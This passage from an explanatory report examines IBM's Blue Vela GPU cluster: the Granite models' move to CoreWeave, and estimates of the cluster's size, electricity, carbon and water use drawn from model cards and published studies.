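Granite 3.1 and 3.3 needed far less computing than Granite 3.0 because they built on it. For Granite 3.1, IBM extended the amount of text a model can process at once from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. IBM's *Granite-3.1-3B-A800M-Base* card puts the extra training at about 500 billion tokens, 5 percent of the number already used to train that model. Granite 3.3 added the ability to fill in a gap in the middle of a text, which is useful for completing code. IBM's cards still list 12 trillion tokens for the 3.3 models, so adding up the totals for each version would count the same training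 on Blue Vela more than once.

The last model that IBM's cards link to Blue Vela is an early version of Granite 4.0. IBM's *Granite-4.0-Tiny-Base-Preview* (2025) card, dated 2 May, describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. It had been trained on 2.5 trillion tokens by then. Soule and Bergmann wrote in *IBM Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview* that IBM planned to train it on at least 15 trillion.

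### The move to CoreWeave

IBM trained the finished Granite 4.0 models elsewhere. IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Small* card, from October 2025, lists a cluster at CoreWeave built from NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 systems. Each system is a rack of 72 newer GPUs connected by NVLink, which on Blue Vela connects only the eight GPUs in a node. InfiniBand links the racks at 400 gigabits per second, the same speed as Blue Vela's adapters. IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-1B-Base* card lists the same cluster for the smaller Nano models.

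This conflicts with IBM's transparency report, published two months later, which lists 256 H100s for Granite 4.0 Tiny and 1,024 for Granite 4.0 Small. The model cards are probably right about the released models, because IBM seems to have filled in this part of the report for an earlier version. The report describes Small as having 30 billion parameters and using 6 billion per token, but the released model has 32 billion and uses 9 billion. At least one other figure in the report, a water measurement, dates from April 2025, when IBM was still training the Tiny preview on Blue Vela.

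CoreWeave's *Inside IBM Granite 4.0* introduces a talk with IBM's Brian Belgodere, one of the engineers who described Blue Vela in 2024, as an account of "training entirely on NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 infrastructure". This suggests that IBM did not begin any of the released models on H100s and finish them on GB200s, though that remains possible. The figure of 1,024 H100s for Small may still come from a large job on Blue Vela, but one that did not produce the released model.

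IBM moved to CoreWeave because it needed more and faster computing to keep Granite on schedule, IBM vice president Danny Barnett said in CoreWeave's case study. IBM also wanted someone else to handle hardware faults. CoreWeave provided several thousand GB200s and advertises a speed gain of more than 80 percent, but it doesn't say what it compared them with, so the figure can't be taken as the GB200's advantage over Blue Vela.

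IBM also trained later models at CoreWeave. According to its *Granite-4.1-30B-Base* card, IBM trained that model on the GB200 cluster in five phases, using 14.9 trillion tokens in total. By the six-operations rule, this required about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than four times as much as Granite 3.0 8B. At the average speed of the Granite 3.0 runs, 1,024 of Blue Vela's H100s would have taken about 160 days to train it.

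IBM says it also trained Granite 4.2, released in August 2026, on the GB200 cluster. The model's training included more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Some GPUs generated attempts while others updated the model. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes tasks in software engineering, command-line work, and search.

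It is unclear whether Blue Vela is still running. In a case study, CoreWeave calls it IBM's "previous supercomputer", which could mean IBM has retired it or only that it came first. Hillery Hunter of IBM says in the same case study that the company is "adding" the GB200 cluster, which suggests IBM meant to keep its existing machines. Blue Vela could also be doing work that model cards seldom record, such as the fine-tuning and testing that Spriggs and Belgodere mention. IBM has not announced a shutdown, but it also has not credited Blue Vela with any of the main Granite language models it released in 2026.

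## Estimates of size, electricity, carbon and water

IBM doesn't appear to have published a total GPU count for Blue Vela. The largest job it has reported there used 1,024 GPUs, so the cluster has at least that many. Gershon and colleagues give the cluster's size only as a percentage increase over the GPU capacity that IBM Research had for training in 2023, and they don't say how many GPUs that was. The part of Blue Vela running by July 2024 had added 104 percent to the 2023 capacity, and they expected the complete machine to add 214 percent by the end of 2024.

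The complete machine would be about 2.06 times the size of the first part, based on the ratio of the two percentages (2.14 ÷ 1.04). IBM therefore planned about four compute pods in all if it started with two, or about six if it started with three. We need the 2023 baseline to tell which.

Vela probably made up most of that baseline. AIwire reported that it had 60 racks, which would have held 1,440 GPUs with three GPU servers per rack and 2,880 after IBM moved to six in 2023. In early 2023, The Next Platform, a computing news site, estimated Vela's theoretical peak at 27.9 petaflops (quadrillion FLOPs per second). That estimate is consistent with both counts because NVIDIA gives the A100 two ratings for high-precision arithmetic, depending on which circuits are used. The rating of 19.5 trillion FLOPs per second implies about 1,430 GPUs, and the rating of 9.7 trillion implies about 2,880.

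IBM's documents give only minimum GPU counts. Its engineers tested Vela's network on up to 1,752 GPUs, and Seelam mentions a GPU cluster of more than 200 nodes, or over 1,600 GPUs. This table shows what different baselines would mean for Blue Vela.

| Assumed 2023 baseline | H100s in the first part | H100s when complete | Pods when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 985 GPUs (makes the first part one pod) | 1,024 | 2,108 | 2.1 |
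| 1,440 GPUs (60 racks of three servers) | 1,498 | 3,082 | 3.0 |
| 1,969 GPUs (makes the first part two pods) | 2,048 | 4,214 | 4.1 |
| 2,880 GPUs (60 racks of six servers) | 2,995 | 6,163 | 6.0 |

The baseline may differ from Vela's full size. IBM moved Vela's nodes between training and serving, so IBM Research may have had only some of them for training. IBM Research also had other training clusters on its own premises, which would raise the baseline.

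"Capacity" might also mean computing power rather than the number of GPUs. An H100 has about 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100, so that reading would cut the table's H100 counts by more than two-thirds. Even the largest baseline would then give only about 950 H100s in the first part and 1,900 in the complete machine.

An IBM slide from April 2024 suggests that Blue Vela was bigger than that. The slide, in *IBM Vendor Update Storage* (Maestas, 2024), describes the first phase as "1000s of HGX GPUs", HGX being NVIDIA's eight-GPU server platform. Taken literally, that means at least two pods, but it is a round number in a vendor's presentation.

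The other evidence is the 7.7 million GPU-hours that IBM used to develop Granite 3.0. If IBM used them all on Blue Vela between the start of production and the models' release, 203 days later, the average number of GPUs at work was:

7,700,000 ÷ (203 × 24) ≈ 1,580

An initial installation of 950 GPUs looks too small for this workload. Some of the work may have run earlier or on another cluster, but Blue Vela also trained other models during those months, and no cluster is busy every hour.

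The likely range is therefore three to six pods, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 H100s. Four pods is a reasonable single guess, because it assumes a baseline only slightly above the largest test IBM reported on Vela. These estimates are for the machine IBM planned, and IBM may have installed fewer pods.

### Was IBM's next cluster twice the size?

CoreWeave's case study offers another way to estimate Blue Vela's size. According to the case study, "several thousand GB200s" gave IBM a supercomputer twice the size of Blue Vela. CoreWeave has announced results for this new cluster, called Carina, on MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware. With 2,496 GPUs, Carina trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model to a set level of quality in about 27 minutes, while NVIDIA's entry with 2,560 H100s took 2.1 times as long. From a similar comparison, CoreWeave counts each of Carina's GPUs as 2.15 H100s, which makes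 the 2,496 GPUs equivalent to more than 5,000 H100s.

Half the size of Carina could mean 1,248 GPUs, barely more than one pod, or the computing power of about 2,700 H100s. Both figures count only the 64 of 72 GPUs that the benchmark used in each of 39 racks. Including the idle GPUs raises the computing power to about 3,000 H100s, almost exactly three pods.

A four-pod Blue Vela would also fit if Carina had about 3,800 GPUs. CoreWeave may have enlarged the cluster after the benchmark, and NVIDIA described IBM as "scaling to thousands of Blackwell GPUs", the generation that includes the GB200. CoreWeave's wording is also imprecise. A GB200 is a module with two GPUs, so several thousand GB200s could mean twice as many GPUs.

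"Twice the size" is therefore believable if it refers to computing power. For it to be true of GPU counts, Blue Vela would have to be very small, or Carina much larger than it was in the benchmark. CoreWeave also had no commercial reason to compare GPU counts, the less impressive measure.

### Was Blue Vela in the world's top ten?

According to CoreWeave, Blue Vela "was already ranked among the top 10 largest in the world". CoreWeave doesn't say which ranking this was, when it was made or how size was measured.

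*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) ranked the systems in a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers by the total theoretical speed of their chips in 16-bit arithmetic, the natural measure for AI training. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. A six-pod Blue Vela would have had about 3 percent as many chips.

Blue Vela was not especially large for 2024 either. Pilz and colleagues put the peak 8-bit performance of Microsoft's 2023 Eagle at 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, equal to about 14,700 H100s and more than twice a six-pod Blue Vela. They also cite public estimates that NVIDIA had made 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s by the end of 2024. Nine clusters slightly larger than six pods would have needed only about 56,000 of them, so it is very unlikely that only nine companies had built a cluster that large.

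Blue Vela could rank highly partly because the list is incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes none of the H100s at Amazon's cloud business or Apple, which have about 200,000 and 180,000 respectively, according to public reports. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the online version of the dataset, has the same gap. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, now directs readers to a newer database.

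The best-known ranking, the TOP500, depends on owners submitting results. It also measures high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulations than for AI. The Next Platform calculated that Vela's peak speed would have ranked 15th on the November 2022 list if IBM had entered it. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 67 trillion FLOPs per second for such arithmetic, so four pods would have a peak of about 274 petaflops, nearly ten times the estimate for Vela. A top-ten place was therefore conceivable, but CoreWeave cites no TOP500 result, which leaves its claim without visible support. For AI computing power, the claim was almost certainly wrong by the time CoreWeave made it.

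### Electricity

IBM estimates that the final training run of Granite 3.0 8B used 757 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity:

832,102 GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 1.3 ≈ 757,000 kWh

The 0.7 kW is the maximum power NVIDIA specifies for an H100. The 1.3 is the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.3, cooling, power conversion and other building equipment use another 0.3 kWh for every kWh the computers use.

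IBM doesn't explain how it arrived at a PUE of 1.3, but the figure is plausible, since the company's data centers averaged 1.39 in 2025 according to IBM's *Energy and emissions*. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) cites 2023 averages of 1.14 for specialized AI data centers and 1.43 for US data centers overall. At those values, the run would have used 664 and 833 MWh respectively, so an error in the PUE probably wouldn't change the estimate by much more than 10%.

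A larger problem is that IBM counted only the GPUs. The PUE doesn't make up for this, because the servers' main processors, memory, fans and network adapters, along with the network switches and storage, count as part of the computers' own electricity use. The eight GPUs in a node can draw 5.6 kW, but a whole node can draw over 10 kW, based on NVIDIA's figure of more than 40 kW for a four-node rack.

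Epoch AI accounts for hardware other than the GPUs by multiplying the GPUs' rated power by 1.82. Pilz and colleagues earlier used 2.03. The table shows the results of each multiplier for the training run and for one compute pod, using IBM's power usage effectiveness (PUE) throughout.

| Method | Granite 3.0 8B final run | One pod of 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, GPUs only | 757 MWh | 0.93 MW |
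| Epoch AI's multiplier, 1.82 | 1,378 MWh | 1.70 MW |
| Pilz and colleagues' multiplier, 2.03 | 1,537 MWh | 1.89 MW |

The two higher estimates for the run are probably too high, because they assume that all the equipment constantly draws its maximum power. GPUs draw less when they wait for data or for each other. Pilz and colleagues compared peak and average power for supercomputers that reported both, and found that the peak was about 1.5 times the average. Dividing the two estimates by 1.5 gives between 920 and 1,025 MWh. This correction is rough, because the averages came from the TOP500's benchmark, not from AI training. IBM left out the other hardware, which lowers its estimate, but assumed full GPU power, which raises it. The corrected estimates suggest that these two simplifications partly cancel out, and that the true figure may be 20 to 35 percent above IBM's. Power readings from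 Blue Vela's monitoring system could probably show how much electricity the run actually used.

A building must be able to supply a pod's peak power, not just its average, so the figure of 0.93 MW per pod is too low for planning. Four pods would need about 3.7 MW by IBM's method and about 6.8 MW by Epoch AI's. For comparison, Colossus needs about 300 MW.

IBM's method can also be applied to the whole development of Granite 3.0:

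7.7 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 1.3 ≈ 7,000 MWh

This is about nine times the electricity of the 8B model's final run. One pod running continuously would take a little over ten months to use that much. Pilz and colleagues equate 300 MW with the demand of 250,000 households. On that basis, the final run used about as much electricity as 70 households do in a year, and the whole development used about as much as 670.

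### Carbon

IBM estimated emissions by multiplying the 757 MWh by a US average of 0.39 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh, which gives 295 tonnes for the 8B model's final run. Carbon dioxide equivalent counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The same rate gives about 2,700 tonnes for all Granite 3.0 development. Any error in the electricity estimate carries over into these figures.

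*Granite Code Models* gives emissions of about 455 tonnes for pre-training the earlier code models, using a US average of 0.423 kilograms per kWh. That implies about 1,080 MWh of electricity, which would produce about 420 tonnes at the newer rate of 0.39. The conversion rate therefore explains part of the gap between 455 and 295 tonnes. The rest is weak evidence about Blue Vela's efficiency, because the 295 tonnes cover one model and the 455 tonnes cover a family of models that IBM trained partly on Vela.

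IBM also says that Blue Vela's data center uses 100 percent renewable energy. This seems to contradict the estimates, but companies have two ways of counting emissions from electricity:

- Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the building. The company's contracts make no difference.
- Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has bought. A company can buy power from a particular wind farm, for example, or buy certificates that give it the sole right to claim a certain amount of renewable generation.

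An ordinary grid delivers a mixture of power from all its plants, whatever contracts its customers have signed. A data center can therefore report substantial location-based emissions and zero market-based emissions for the same electricity, so IBM's figure of 295 tonnes and its renewable claim can both be correct.

IBM's estimates only roughly follow the location-based method, which uses the emissions rate of the local grid. That rate can be far above or below the national average. *Granite Code Models* states that its estimate does not account for where the data centers are. The 295 tonnes for Granite 3.0 8B are best read as the emissions from generating 757 MWh with the average US mix of power plants.

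The renewable claim is also hard to evaluate. Gershon and colleagues make it in half a sentence and don't explain whether the electricity comes from a direct contract, certificates or the data center's landlord. IBM's *Energy and climate* says that the company prioritizes leasing space in data centers where renewable electricity is available, but IBM hasn't said whether it leases Blue Vela's building. The meaning of the claim also depends on the period over which IBM matches its renewable purchases to its electricity use. A company that matches them over a year can claim 100 percent even if its computers run on gas power on windless nights. A training cluster runs day and night, so it could run on gas power for many of the hours covered by such a claim.

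Neither method, as IBM applies it, includes the emissions from manufacturing the servers and GPUs.

### Water

IBM estimates that the 8B model's final run used 2.1 million liters of water, somewhat less than an Olympic swimming pool holds. It multiplied the run's electricity use, 757,000 kWh, by 2.83 liters per kWh, the rate it measured at Blue Vela's data center in April 2025. This is the only environmental estimate that IBM clearly ties to a measurement at the site.

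The usual measure of this kind is water usage effectiveness, the water a data center uses divided by the electricity its computers use. The divisor leaves out the electricity for cooling and other building equipment. If IBM's 2.83 follows this definition, IBM should have multiplied it by the electricity before applying the PUE:

832,102 GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 2.83 liters per kWh ≈ 1.65 million liters

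IBM calls the reading "data center water efficiency" but doesn't define it. If IBM divided the water by the building's total electricity, 2.1 million liters is the correct result. IBM may have followed the sample answer in Stanford's questionnaire, which also multiplies a model's training energy by a water rate without separating out the computers' share of that energy.

The lower figure still counts only the GPUs, so it isn't necessarily more accurate. Adding the other hardware with Epoch AI's multiplier, then dividing by 1.5 to convert peak power to average power, gives about 707,000 kWh for the computers. At 2.83 liters per kWh, that is 2.0 million liters of water, close to IBM's figure.

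The date of the reading is another weakness. IBM released the model in October 2024, so it took the reading at least six months after the main training run. A data center's water use per kWh can change with the weather and the load on its computers, and one reading doesn't show how much it varied at this site. For comparison, Stanford's sample answer uses 1.8 liters per kWh, a 2021 estimate for US data centers. At that rate, IBM's method would give about 1.4 million liters. For all Granite 3.0 development, IBM's own rate and method give about 20 million liters.

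The reading of 2.83 liters per kWh shows that Blue Vela's data center used water even though its racks were cooled with air. The site's lack of a water supply had ruled out IBM's usual rack cooling, which pipes water to the rack. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes an eight-H100 server cooled that way, with water supplied at 15.5 °C. A building without such pipes can still use water elsewhere, because air can carry heat from the computer rooms to equipment that releases the heat outdoors by evaporating water. IBM hasn't said whether Blue Vela's building works this way, or whether the site's water supply changed between the cluster's design and April 2025.
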